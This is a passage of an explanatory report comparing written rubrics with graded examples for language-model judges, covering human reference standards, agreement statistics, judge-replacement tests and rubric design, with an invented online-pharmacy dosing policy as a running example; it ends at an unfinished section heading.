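# Language model judges: written rubrics compared with graded examples

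## What a language model judge is and the two ways to give it a standard

A language model judge is a language model that scores or labels the output of another system, usually another language model. Some papers call judges autoraters, autograders or verifiers. Developers use them to check things that a simple program can't, such as whether a summary is fair or whether a customer-service reply followed the company's rules. People can check these things too, but slowly and at some expense. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) describe judges as the default way to evaluate generated text at scale.

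Developers can use a judge to check whether outputs comply with a policy, which is a set of written rules. The judge reads a transcript and returns a verdict on whether the reply complies. To do this it needs a standard, which a developer can supply either as a rubric that describes the standard in words or as graded examples, which are outputs that people have already judged.

The choice between a written rubric and graded examples affects a judge's consistency and transfer. A judge is consistent if its verdict stays the same when only irrelevant features of the instructions or examples change. It transfers if it stays accurate when the policy, the domain or the judging model changes.

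### What the judge receives and returns

A judge receives at least the output and some account of what to look for. In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) gave their judge a user's instruction, the response to it, a rubric, and a reference answer. The judge returned written feedback and then a whole number from 1 to 5. Rao and Callison-Burch's software gives the judge a single yes-or-no item in each call and gets back "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess", with a sentence or two of explanation. A person can use the explanations to audit the verdicts, though Rao and Callison-Burch caution that they are rationalizations a model produces after the fact and do not replace human review.

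A judge can also compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one or declare a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tests both methods. Separate scores may miss small differences that a direct comparison picks up. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems (10 systems make 45 pairs, 100 make 4,950), and the order of the two answers can affect the choice. When pairs of very similar answers were shown in both orders, OpenAI's GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 65% of cases and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in 24%. Scoring each answer separately avoids this problem, but Zheng and colleagues expected scores to change more than comparisons if the judging model changed.

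A compliance judge nearly always has to score outputs one at a time. Comparing two replies doesn't establish whether either can be sent, because the better one may still break a rule. Compliance judging is therefore subject to the instability of single scores when the model changes.

### Rubrics, reference answers and graded examples

A rubric is a written statement of what to look for and how to score it. The idea comes from educational measurement. A holistic rubric asks for one overall judgement, such as whether a reply complies with the policy. An analytic rubric breaks the standard into items, called criteria, and asks for a separate judgement on each. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, add a type they call atomic, in which every criterion is a yes-or-no proposition. You can also think of this type as an analytic rubric with the smallest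 possible scale. Criteria may also have ordered levels, or unordered categories such as "too short", "about right" and "too long".

An analytic rubric also needs a way to combine the verdicts on individual criteria into an overall verdict. Rao and Callison-Burch's software adds up the weights of the criteria that a text meets, subtracts any penalties, and divides by the total positive weight, which gives a score between 0 and 1. This suits an exam but works rather badly for a policy. A reply that meets nine of ten equally weighted criteria scores 0.9, even if the tenth forbids disclosing a patient's records and the reply should therefore fail outright.

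A reference answer is a model answer to the same question, without a grade. It mostly helps when the judge would otherwise have to work out the right answer itself. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade candidate answers to ten maths questions, showing the answers in both orders. With the default prompt, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. When they first had GPT-4 solve each problem on its own and put its solution in the prompt, the failures fell to 3 of 20.

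Kim and colleagues measured the same thing by leaving out one input at a time when they trained a small version of their judge. When they trained it with all the inputs, its scores on new rubrics correlated with GPT-4's at 0.847, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation fell to 0.745 without the rubric and to 0.626 without the reference answer.

A reference answer does not show how far another answer may depart from it and still pass. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade written legal answers, cites a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 scripts. The graders had a reference solution but no scheme for awarding points. The highest and lowest marks for the same script differed by 6.47 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 18.

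A graded example is an output together with the verdict or score that people gave it. It can answer a different question from the one being judged, and because it carries a grade, it can show a failure as well as a success. The reference answer in Kim and colleagues' design is somewhat like a graded example, because it is designed to earn a 5, but it doesn't show the judge the boundary between a 2 and a 3.

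*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) lists reference answers, labelled examples and rubrics as separate aids, though a developer can combine them. This report calls a judge rubric-conditioned if it receives the standard only as written text, and example-calibrated if it receives the standard only through graded examples. Those examples can be written into the prompt, retrieved by a search for similar cases, or used to train the judge.

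### Early history

Judges of this kind took shape in 2023. Until then, automatic scoring often measured how many words an output shared with a reference text, and these scores matched human opinion poorly on open-ended writing. Zheng and colleagues tested whether a strong model could replace human judges. They collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on six models' answers to 80 questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, and the voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. When ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers were included, the figures were 66% and 63%. The experiment compared GPT-4 with people's overall preferences, which combined accuracy, relevance and creativity, and did not test whether a judge can apply a rule.

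Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, put written criteria into the prompt. Their judge received a description of the task and a definition of one quality, such as coherence. It then wrote out its own evaluation steps and filled in a score. Models tended to hand out the same whole number again and again, often a 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, so Liu and colleagues replaced the single score with an average over all the possible scores, each weighted by its probability:

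$$\text{score} = \sum_{i} p(s_i)\, s_i$$

Here $s_i$ is a possible score and $p(s_i)$ is the probability that the model gives it. GPT-4's probabilities were not available, so they were estimated by running it 20 times. On summaries of news articles, the resulting ranking had an average correlation of 0.514 with people's rankings, compared with 0.474 for the best earlier measure.

Prometheus went further, to rubrics that the user supplies. Kim and colleagues wrote 50 rubrics by hand and had GPT-4 expand them to 1,000. GPT-4 also wrote 20,000 instructions to go with the rubrics, and 100,000 responses with feedback and scores. Kim and colleagues then trained an open model of 13 billion parameters on this data. On 45 test cases, each with its own rubric, the model's scores correlated with human scores at 0.897, about level with GPT-4's 0.882 and far above the 0.392 of the cheaper GPT-3.5. The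 small model had learned to apply rubrics written by others, although 45 cases is not many and Kim and colleagues had left out coding and maths.

Examples played a smaller part in this early work. When Zheng and colleagues put three sample judgements into GPT-4's prompt, its consistency when they swapped the order of the answers rose from 65.0% to 77.5%. GPT-4 had written those judgements itself, so they were not human-graded examples. They noted that a more consistent judge may not be more accurate, and mostly did without the examples, which also made each call four times as expensive.

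### What each format conveys

A rubric states a rule and leaves the judge to interpret and apply it. The rule applies to every case its wording covers, including cases nobody foresaw. Its weakness is that the wording can be vague. Under the coherence criterion in Liu and colleagues' prompt, for example, a summary should be well structured and well organized, and should build up to "a coherent body of information about a topic". Someone who doesn't know what coherence is will learn little from this, and two people who do know may still disagree about whether a summary deserves a 3 or a 4.

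Unlike a written rubric, a graded example leaves no room for interpretation in the case it covers, because it gives the verdict. But the judge has to infer the rule for other cases, and any small set of examples will fit more than one rule.

People who mark essays have long used both written rubrics and graded examples. In the US national school assessment, every scorer gets a scoring guide and a set of anchor papers, which are student answers chosen to illustrate the scores, with notes explaining each score. According to *Training Packets*, from NCES, the agency responsible for the tests, the trainer first reads out the guide's description of each score level and then takes the scorers through the anchor papers and some practice sets. Nagl reports that rubrics raise agreement between human raters, especially when the rubrics are analytic, written for the task, and accompanied by sample answers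 or rater training.

Combining written criteria with graded examples can also help a language model. Rao and Callison-Burch had a judge decide 819 times whether a student's chemistry answer met a given criterion. The judge was right in 78.0% of cases with the criteria alone and in 80.7% with five graded examples added. With the examples, it got 54 decisions right that it had got wrong before, but 32 wrong that it had got right, for a net gain of 22 correct decisions.

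### An invented example: the pharmacy clause

The following case is invented. An online pharmacy runs an assistant that answers customers' questions, and its policy contains this clause:

> The assistant may say what a medicine is for and may quote the dose printed on its label. It must not recommend a dose for a particular person.

As an analytic rubric, the clause might become two yes-or-no criteria, with the rule that a reply complies only if it meets both:

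1. Any dose in the reply is one printed on the medicine's label.
2. The reply does not recommend a dose for a particular person.

Criterion 1 forbids the assistant from giving a general dose taken from another source, such as a textbook. The clause permits the assistant to quote the label but does not expressly forbid this, so even this criterion required a decision.

Alternatively, the pharmacy could ask its pharmacists to grade some transcripts and give those to the judge:

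| Transcript | Pharmacists' verdict |
|---|---|
| A user asks what cetirizine is for. The assistant answers that it relieves hay fever and other allergies. | Complies |
| A user asks what dose the ibuprofen packet gives for adults. The assistant quotes the packet. | Complies |
| A user of 70 with kidney trouble asks how much ibuprofen to take. The assistant recommends half the dose on the label. | Violates |
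| A user writes that the dose on the label has not helped with back pain. The assistant recommends taking one tablet more than the label allows. | Violates |

Written rubrics and graded examples both work well for most questions. But suppose a parent says their child weighs 30 kg and asks how much liquid painkiller to give. The assistant quotes the weight table on the label and points to the 30 kg row.

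The reply meets criterion 1, since every figure in it comes from the label. Whether it meets criterion 2 depends on what counts as recommending. The assistant only helped the parent read the packet, which the clause allows. But the parent asked about one child and got one dose for that child, and it is hard to say what more a recommendation would include. A careful reader could defend either verdict from the text.

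The four transcripts also leave the question open. In both of the transcripts that the pharmacists failed, the assistant departed from the label dose and picked out a dose for the person in question. The grades are therefore consistent with two rules. If a reply violates the policy when its dose departs from the label, the reply to the parent complies. If a reply violates the policy when it picks out a dose for a particular person, the reply to the parent is a violation.

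If the pharmacists marked the parent's transcript as a violation, adding it as a fifth graded example would settle that case and give the judge good guidance for a child of 25 kg. It would help less with a case where the assistant quotes the whole table and leaves the parent to find the row, because a verdict alone doesn't include the reason for it.

The pharmacy could also settle the case by adding to the rubric that pointing to a row of a dosing table counts as recommending. That sentence would cover every child and every table. But somebody has to think of the case before writing the sentence, whereas the pharmacists will find it in the transcripts once a parent asks.

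## Setting the human standard and measuring agreement with it

Whichever format the pharmacy chooses, it needs a set of human verdicts, called the human reference standard, to check the judge against. Without it, nobody can tell whether a change to the rubric or the examples improved the judge.

### Collecting the verdicts

The graders should be the people whose opinion would settle a dispute about the policy, here the pharmacists. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, recommend at least three graders, who should be experts where a developer can get them and highly trained crowd-workers otherwise. With only two graders, a disagreement leaves no majority, and the check then mostly measures which of the two the judge resembles.

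*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) has a design worth copying. Three senior physicians who had not helped write the rubrics decided whether each of 159 answers met each criterion, without seeing one another's verdicts or the judge's. To assess one physician, the researchers compared that physician's verdicts with those of the other two, and a fourth physician decided wherever those two disagreed.

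The developer should keep every grader's original verdict even after settling a dispute, because the originals show how far people agree. The developer should also read the disputes. If the pharmacists split over the parent who asked about a 30 kg child, the clause is probably unclear, and rewriting it will help more than taking a vote.

The transcripts should come from the assistant that the judge will check, because the human standard may be less reliable for some systems' replies than for others. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), groups of physicians graded medical answers from 11 models. Agreement was poor in about 6% of cases for the three models on which they agreed best, compared with 28.6% for Claude Opus 4.6.

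The items used to check the judge also have to be kept separate from the items it is given as examples. If a transcript appears both in the prompt as a graded example and in the check, the judge can simply copy the verdict. This is a particular risk for a judge that retrieves similar cases, since the case most similar to any transcript is the transcript itself. Near copies can also give away the verdict. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, had three models' answers to every question in a health benchmark, so they kept all questions in their judges' training data out of the evaluation set. The pharmacy should likewise keep all transcripts about the same customer question together, either in the examples or in the check.

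Rubrics need to be tested on fresh transcripts just as much as graded examples do. A developer who rewords a criterion after reading the judge's mistakes on 200 transcripts has fitted the rubric to those transcripts, so the judge's agreement with human graders on them will overstate its agreement on new ones.

### Agreement statistics

Suppose the pharmacists grade 200 fresh transcripts and find 20 violations. The judge flags 24 transcripts, and the pharmacists find violations in 14 of them.

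| | Pharmacists: violates | Pharmacists: complies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: violates | 14 | 10 | 24 |
| Judge: complies | 6 | 170 | 176 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Raw agreement is the share of transcripts on which the two verdicts match, here (14 + 170) / 200 = 0.92. This is only slightly higher than the 0.90 that a judge would get by never flagging anything.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each of them flags. If $p_o$ is raw agreement and $p_e$ is chance agreement, then

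$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The pharmacists flag 10% of transcripts and the judge flags 12%. By chance they would both flag 0.10 × 0.12 = 0.012 of them and both pass 0.90 × 0.88 = 0.792, so chance agreement is 0.804. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804), or 0.59. The judge that never flags anything gets a kappa of 0.

Precision is the share of flags that are right, 14/24 or 0.58. Recall is the share of violations that the judge flags, 14/20 or 0.70. F1 is their harmonic mean, 0.64. These figures leave out the 170 correct passes, which is useful when violations are rare.

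Precision and recall are the first figures to look at for a yes-or-no compliance verdict, because a missed violation may reach a patient, whereas a false flag takes up a few minutes of a pharmacist's time. F1 weights the two errors equally, and kappa doesn't show which kind the judge makes. Kappa is still a useful summary, mainly because you can also compute it for two pharmacists.

Papers on rubrics often report macro F1, which averages the F1 for violations with the F1 for compliant replies. In the pharmacy's case these are 0.64 and 0.96, so macro F1 is 0.80. Macro F1 is harder to inflate than raw agreement, but it can still seem acceptable when the judge misses 30% of violations.

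Most of these numbers depend on how common violations are. Say the judge still catches 70% of violations and wrongly flags 5.6% of compliant replies, but only one reply in 100 breaks the policy. Precision then falls from 0.58 to 0.11 and kappa from 0.59 to 0.18. A developer who adds violations to the sample can measure recall better, but the precision and kappa from that sample won't apply to live traffic. If the added violations come from the judge's own flags, measured recall will be too high.

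Estimating recall precisely takes more violations than this sample has. The 95% Wilson interval, a margin of error for proportions that works fairly well in small samples, runs from about 0.48 to 0.85, so the pharmacy can't tell whether its judge misses half of all violations or one in seven. With 100 violations and the same recall, the interval would run from 0.60 to 0.78, but at the current rate the pharmacists would have to grade 1,000 transcripts to find that many.

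Ordered scores need another statistic. If the pharmacists rate replies for clarity from 1 to 5, a 4 in place of a 5 is a smaller miss than a 1 in place of a 5, but basic kappa counts both as disagreements. Kendall's tau compares rankings. For every pair of replies, it asks whether the judge and the pharmacists put them in the same order. With $n$ replies, $C$ pairs in the same order and $D$ in the opposite order,

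$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. If the pharmacists give four replies 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the judge gives them 2, 1, 3 and 5, then five of the six pairs match and tau is 0.67. (Some versions adjust for ties.)

Tau is useful to a developer who wants to know which replies are clearer. It is a poor check on a judge that applies a cut-off, because a judge that scores everything one point too low still has a perfect tau. Yes-or-no verdicts also leave few ordered pairs for tau to compare. The pharmacy's 200 transcripts make 19,900 pairs, but the pharmacists' verdicts differ in only 3,600 of them.

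### How far people agree with each other

The pharmacy's kappa of 0.59 is hard to interpret without the kappa between two pharmacists. In finance and law, two experts may agree no more closely than that. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,100 professional questions, each with a rubric of 10 to 30 yes-or-no criteria, from 182 professionals. For 101 of these questions, two experts and three candidate judges read answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and marked each criterion as present or absent.

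The two experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.589. The best judge, GPT-4.1, averaged 0.605 with them. The order reverses on macro F1, with 0.813 between the experts and 0.802 for GPT-4.1, so I would call it a tie. Claude Haiku 4.5 was clearly behind, with a kappa of 0.535.

Independent experts had already reviewed the criteria and accepted 93.9% of them as valid. Professionals can accept nearly every criterion in a rubric and still disagree fairly often about whether a particular answer meets a given criterion.

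OpenAI ran a larger check for HealthBench, its 2025 benchmark of health conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes and reanalyses the data. In the check, 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 cases, each consisting of a conversation, a model's response and one of 34 shared criteria. The median number of physicians per case was two, and physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI used as the judge, reached a macro F1 of 0.709 and agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

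This result doesn't hold everywhere. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, tested judges on 412 rows of the original physicians' data. Judges working in English had agreement scores of 0.667 to 0.674 with the physicians, compared with 0.728 among the physicians themselves.

Disagreement between physicians limits the score any judge can get. The usual calculation compares the judge with each physician's verdict separately, so when two physicians split, the judge must disagree with one of them. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applies this calculation to 3,000 of the HealthBench cases. If every case had exactly two physicians and 22.5% were split, a judge that got every unanimous case right would still match only 89% of the verdicts.

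The physicians would match each other in only 77.5% of those cases. A judge can therefore score above the human figure by matching the consensus where there is one, since the split cases have no agreed answer. GPT-4.1's small lead in PRBench is thus no evidence that it understands law better than a lawyer does.

Comparing a judge with people also requires using the same target for both. In *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians had a macro F1 of 0.756 with each other, but 0.858 and 0.898 with the final standard, which reviewers had settled partly from those same physicians' verdicts. Comparing a judge with that standard and physicians with each other therefore gives the judge an easier target. On one rubric in Mukherjee and colleagues' study, the judges' scores had a correlation of 0.418 with individual raters and 0.519 with the average of three raters. Individual raters had a correlation of 0.474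 with each other, so the judges appear worse than people when compared with individual raters and better when compared with the average.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that replacing a few eccentric graders would hardly reduce disagreement. When they removed the votes of seven physicians with outlying pass rates, disagreement fell by 0.06 percentage points. The criterion the physicians were applying explained at most 7% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest was specific to the case. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the conversation more than doubled the odds of a split, whereas genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. This effect explains only about 3% of the variation, but a developer can act on it. For example, if the pharmacy's graders can't see the label that the assistant quoted, some of their disputes will be about the label.

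### Agreement among judges

Language models can share mistakes because they learn from overlapping text and go through similar training. Agreement among several judges may therefore not be a reliable substitute for human grading, which is expensive. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this with 42 judges on two benchmarks in Indian languages. The clearest evidence comes from 1,182 answers in eight languages that three people and five judges scored on the same three rubrics. The table gives average correlations between pairs of raters.

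| Rubric | Judge with judge | Person with person | Judge with person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On the first two rubrics, the judges agreed with each other about as well as people did. But they agreed with people only 58% and 66% as well as people agreed with each other, a gap that the first column alone doesn't show.

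The gap narrows on task quality, where the judges reached 88% of the human level in scoring whether an answer met constraints that a reader can verify. Criterion 1 in the pharmacy's rubric is of this kind, because anyone can look up whether a dose is on the label. I expect a larger gap on criterion 2, which depends on what counts as recommending. I am extrapolating from a single verifiable rubric, though the result held across three subject areas. The gap also varied a lot by language, from large in Bengali to almost nothing in Telugu.

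Averaging several judges helped, but less on the subjective rubrics. Mukherjee and colleagues measure agreement as an angle whose cosine is the correlation, so a smaller angle means closer agreement. On task quality, one person was 56.4° from the average of the other two people, compared with 60.7° for one judge and 55.5° for an average of two judges. On linguistic acceptability, the figures were 64.4° for a person, 75.4° for one judge and 67.6° for an average of all five. They estimate that even an unlimited number of such judges would agree with people less closely than another person does on both subjective rubrics, linguistic acceptability and hallucinations. For hallucinations, the estimated gap is only 0.8°, which is small for an extrapolation from five judges.

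Graded examples helped somewhat on the second benchmark, which covers health advice. One model, trained on human ratings and then shown more human-rated examples in its prompt, reached a correlation of 0.184 with people, compared with 0.123 for GPT-5.5. Both correlations are low, and only one model was trained and prompted this way.

### Testing whether a judge can replace a person

A developer still has to decide how close a judge must come to human agreement. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping a judge if its agreement with experts cannot be distinguished from the experts' agreement with each other. In the clinical reasoning benchmark, the judge passed if its 95% interval included the physicians' average, or if its score was at least the physicians' lower quartile. A test that looks for a detectable difference is easy to pass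 with a small sample. For example, with 20 violations, a recall of 0.70 is hard to distinguish from one of 0.84.

Calderon and colleagues put the burden of proof on the judge. Their test needs at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 items. It leaves out one rater at a time and compares, for each item, how well the judge and the omitted rater agree with the remaining raters. Suppose pharmacists A and B mark a transcript as a violation, C passes it, and the judge flags it. With C left out, the judge matches A and B while C matches neither, so the judge wins. With A left out, the judge and A both match B but not C, and the tie counts for both.

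For each omitted rater $j$, let $\rho_j^f$ be the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the rater, and $\rho_j^h$ the share on which the rater does at least as well as the judge. The judge beats rater $j$ if a paired t-test supports

$$\rho_j^f > \rho_j^h - \varepsilon$$

after a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the money and effort that the judge saves. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd-workers. For a compliance judge I would want a good reason before using 0.2, since the saving has to be set against the cost of missed violations.

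They tried six models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them with some form of prompt. With a plain prompt, no model passed on ratings of news summaries or on the MT-Bench comparisons from Zheng and colleagues. Adding four graded examples helped nearly every model, and two models then passed on the summaries.

When violations are rare, the basic test can pass a useless judge. Suppose three pharmacists agree on all 200 transcripts, and a judge never flags anything. The judge ties with each pharmacist on the 180 compliant transcripts and loses on the 20 violations, so $\rho_j^f$ is 0.90 and $\rho_j^h$ is 1.00 for every pharmacist. With an allowance of 0.2, the judge passes. Calderon and colleagues saw something similar in the summary ratings. People gave 89% of summaries the top score for factual consistency, and the only model that passed on that quality also gave top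 scores nearly all the time. They offer an adjusted version of the test that gives rare labels more weight, and a compliance check should use it.

A successor to the test, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), deals with this more directly. It takes three human verdicts on each item, replaces one with the judge's, and recalculates agreement with a correction for chance, repeating this on many random resamples of the items. The judge passes if the replacement reliably increases disagreement by no more than 10%. The judge that never flags anything would lower the pharmacists' agreement from 1 to about 0.47, and fail. The graders also don't all have to label the same items, which makes the test easier to fit around pharmacists' working hours.

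Omar and colleagues ran the test with 18 models on 20 datasets. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 when each could use its best form of prompt, and the result depended mainly on the dataset. Graded examples didn't raise the overall pass rate, which was 35.3% with them and 37.3% with a plain prompt. About 100 items were often enough, although yes-or-no labels need more.

They advise against using the test where chance-corrected agreement among people is below 0.2, because a judge that answers at random can start to pass once agreement drops below 0.1. No test of this kind can catch an error that the judge shares with the graders. If the pharmacists overlook a paraphrased dose recommendation and the judge does too, the judge gets credit for agreeing with them.

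## Writing the rubric

Once a developer has human verdicts to check against, they can start writing the rubric. They face these choices, in roughly this order: one overall judgement or several separate ones, yes/no answers or a scale, one call to the judge or one per criterion, how much background to include, and who writes the text. Researchers have tested all of these choices, but mostly on essays and chatbot answers and hardly at all on company policies.

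### One overall judgement or separate criteria

Separate criteria are useful in a compliance judge because each flag shows which rule the reply broke. There is only weak evidence that they also make the judge more accurate, though one might expect this because each question is simpler than "does this reply comply?"

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested the idea on two tasks. For essay marking, they used three sets of school essays that trained raters had given a single overall mark, along with a second dataset that scores the same essays on four or five separate qualities, such as organization and word choice. For instruction following, they used 250 model answers. Three experts had rated each answer from 1 to 5 overall and answered yes/no questions about it, such as whether every chapter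 in a list had a description. Two judges, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, marked everything both overall and item by item. Both models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones.

Model judges and people often use different parts of a scale, so Huynh and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares only rankings. To compare two versions of a rubric, they resampled the items 1,000 times and recalculated the difference in tau each time. They called the difference significant if the middle 95% of the resampled differences excluded zero.

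The table shows each judge's agreement with people's overall scores. Every prompt included three graded examples. For the "combined" columns, the judge scored each criterion in a separate call, and a formula merged the results.

| Task | GPT-4o, overall | GPT-4o, combined | Llama, overall | Llama, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.387 | 0.401 | 0.571 | 0.470 |
| Essays about a story | 0.687 | 0.682 | 0.699 | 0.707 |
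| Essays about an excerpt | 0.644 | 0.644 | 0.680 | 0.671 |
| Instruction following | 0.585 | 0.459 | 0.578 | 0.424 |

Splitting the judgement made almost no difference on most of the essays and was clearly harmful on instruction following. Huynh and colleagues attribute much of this to the formulas that combined the separate judgements. One essay counted as better than another only if it scored at least as high on every quality and higher on at least one, so an essay well ahead on four qualities and slightly behind on the fifth got no credit. They chose this rule as a deliberately cautious lower bound because the two essay datasets measure slightly different things. One scores spelling and grammar, which raters of the argumentative essays were told to ignore. For instruction following they used the share of "yes" answers, which gives a trivial requirement the same weight as a central one.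 The experts' own yes/no answers, combined in this way, had a tau of only 0.534 with their overall scores, so the formula loses a good deal of information even when people fill in the rubric.

They also point to the complexity of the original rubric. The overall rubric for the argumentative essays combined several hard decisions, and GPT-4o matched people better on most of the separate qualities than on the overall score. On the other two sets, which had simpler overall rubrics, it mostly matched them less well on the separate qualities.

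Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organization RAND, compared five grading methods:

- **Single rubric:** the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score in one call.
- **List of items:** the judge answers yes or no to each item in a separate call, and a program adds up the answers.
- **Decomposition:** another model splits the rubric into a tree of weighted criteria, and a program tunes the weights on synthetic examples.
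- **Metaprompting:** another model rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- **Automatic tuning:** a software package called DSPy adjusts the prompt to reduce error on synthetic examples.

They ran these with five models, again old ones (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, a smaller version of each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku), and measured the average distance from the experts' scores as a fraction of the scale. Averaging their results over the five models gives these errors (lower is better). Dashes mark combinations they did not report.

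| Method | School essays | Replies to harmful requests | Biology answers | DNA-ordering tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 0.129 | 0.119 | 0.168 | 0.058 |
| List of items | – | – | 0.146 | 0.092 |
| Decomposition | 0.156 | 0.257 | – | – |
| Metaprompting | 0.135 | 0.454 | 0.182 | 0.117 |
| Automatic tuning | 0.258 | 0.205 | 0.215 | 0.190 |

The single rubric did best on three of the four benchmarks. The report's headline figure, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, comes from comparing a stronger judging model with weaker ones that used the same single rubric, so it measures the difference between models rather than between methods. The table compares the methods directly and is better evidence, but a model wrote the decomposed criteria, so the result doesn't show that criteria written by people would do as badly.

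The exception was the biology benchmark, where the experts had graded against lists of up to 22 items. On that benchmark, the list of items had the lowest average error. The gain came from the three smaller models, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did slightly better with the whole rubric. Most of these differences are within the margin of error.

A rubric for judging compliance needs no weights, because a breach of any one clause is a violation. But this also means that false flags add up across criteria. If a rubric has ten criteria and each wrongly flags 2% of compliant replies, independently of the others, about 18% of compliant replies will fail at least one. This is a reason to split a policy into its distinct rules but no further, and to check the final verdict against the human standard as well as the individual criteria.

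### Splitting the pharmacy clause

The pharmacy's clause lets the assistant quote the dose on the label and forbids it to recommend a dose for a particular person. Suppose someone drafts this criterion for the second half:

> The reply does not recommend an inappropriate dose for a particular person and refers the user to a pharmacist where necessary.

This criterion has several faults. It combines two requirements, so a reply that meets only one has no correct grade. The word "inappropriate" weakens the policy, which forbids any personal recommendation, even a medically sound one. The criterion also requires referrals when "necessary", which the policy clause doesn't cover and a judge can't determine from the transcript.

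Before testing 18 judges in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) removed criteria that combined independent conditions or depended on missing information, such as a requirement for the "most up-to-date" facts with no date given. About 6% of the original criteria were ambiguous or impossible to verify, even though people had written or checked them all. On the remaining 2,458 cases, the best judges did about as well as human annotators. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on met and unmet criteria) of 94.7% on research reports, compared with 94.5% for people. On transcripts of coding agents, GPT-5.4 reached 89.4% and people 90.5%.

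The draft's other fault is that it is worded as a negative, so a "yes" means that something did not happen. Judges sometimes get this backwards. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) describe a HealthBench criterion that a response should meet only if it does not ask the user for more information. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a response made up only of questions. The model correctly explained that the response failed the criterion, but then returned "met".

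Suppose the pharmacists have ruled that pointing the parent of the 30 kg child to one row of the label's table is a violation, but that quoting the whole table is not. A repaired rubric might then read:

1. Does the reply state a dose that is not printed on the medicine's label?
2. Does the reply pick out a dose for a particular person? Pointing to one row of a dosing table counts. Quoting the whole table does not.

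A reply violates the rule if the answer to either question is "yes". A reply that mentions no dose gets "no" on both and passes, so the judge doesn't have to decide whether it satisfies a rule about doses. The second and third sentences of question 2 record the pharmacists' rulings.

Clear wording won't prevent every error. Peng and colleagues found that the leading judges mostly erred by accepting partial evidence as enough or by adding a requirement that the criterion did not contain. In the pharmacy's case, a judge might fail a reply for not telling the user to see a doctor. If this happens in testing, the rubric can state that omitting this advice is not a violation.

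### Yes/no or a scale

The pharmacy needs a yes/no verdict in the end, since it either sends a reply or doesn't. It could still ask the judge for a graded answer and apply a cut-off.

*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the usual source for the view that yes/no marking is better. Its benchmark has 101 research questions and 2,593 criteria. Nine experts and three judges (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) marked 303 reports by research agents as "satisfied", "partially satisfied" or "not satisfied" on each criterion. Macro F1 between judges and experts was between 0.53 and 0.57 with three levels. With two levels it was between 0.72 and 0.76, about 20 points higher.

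The improvement is smaller than it sounds. Sharma and colleagues got the yes/no verdicts by relabelling "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", which removed every disagreement between those two labels. Macro F1 also tends to be lower with more labels. A judge that guessed at random among equally common labels would score 0.50 with two labels and 0.33 with three, a gap of 17 points. The result shows that much of the disagreement involves the middle level, but not that a judge reads a report any better when asked a yes/no question.

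Other evidence also supports yes/no criteria, though. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Mallinar and colleagues, who split rating scales into yes/no criteria and found that raters agreed significantly more. All 48,562 criteria in HealthBench are yes/no, and physicians wrote them. If a developer needs a scale, for instance to rate a reply's clarity, a short one seems safer. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested three numerical scales on 12 human raters and six models. People and models agreed most closely on the 0 to 5 scale and least on the 0 to 10 scale.

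A middle level for compliance is useful only if the replies that receive it are handled differently, for example if a pharmacist reads every "unclear" reply before it is sent. Otherwise someone has to decide later whether those replies comply, and it is better to write that decision into the rubric.

### One call or one call per criterion

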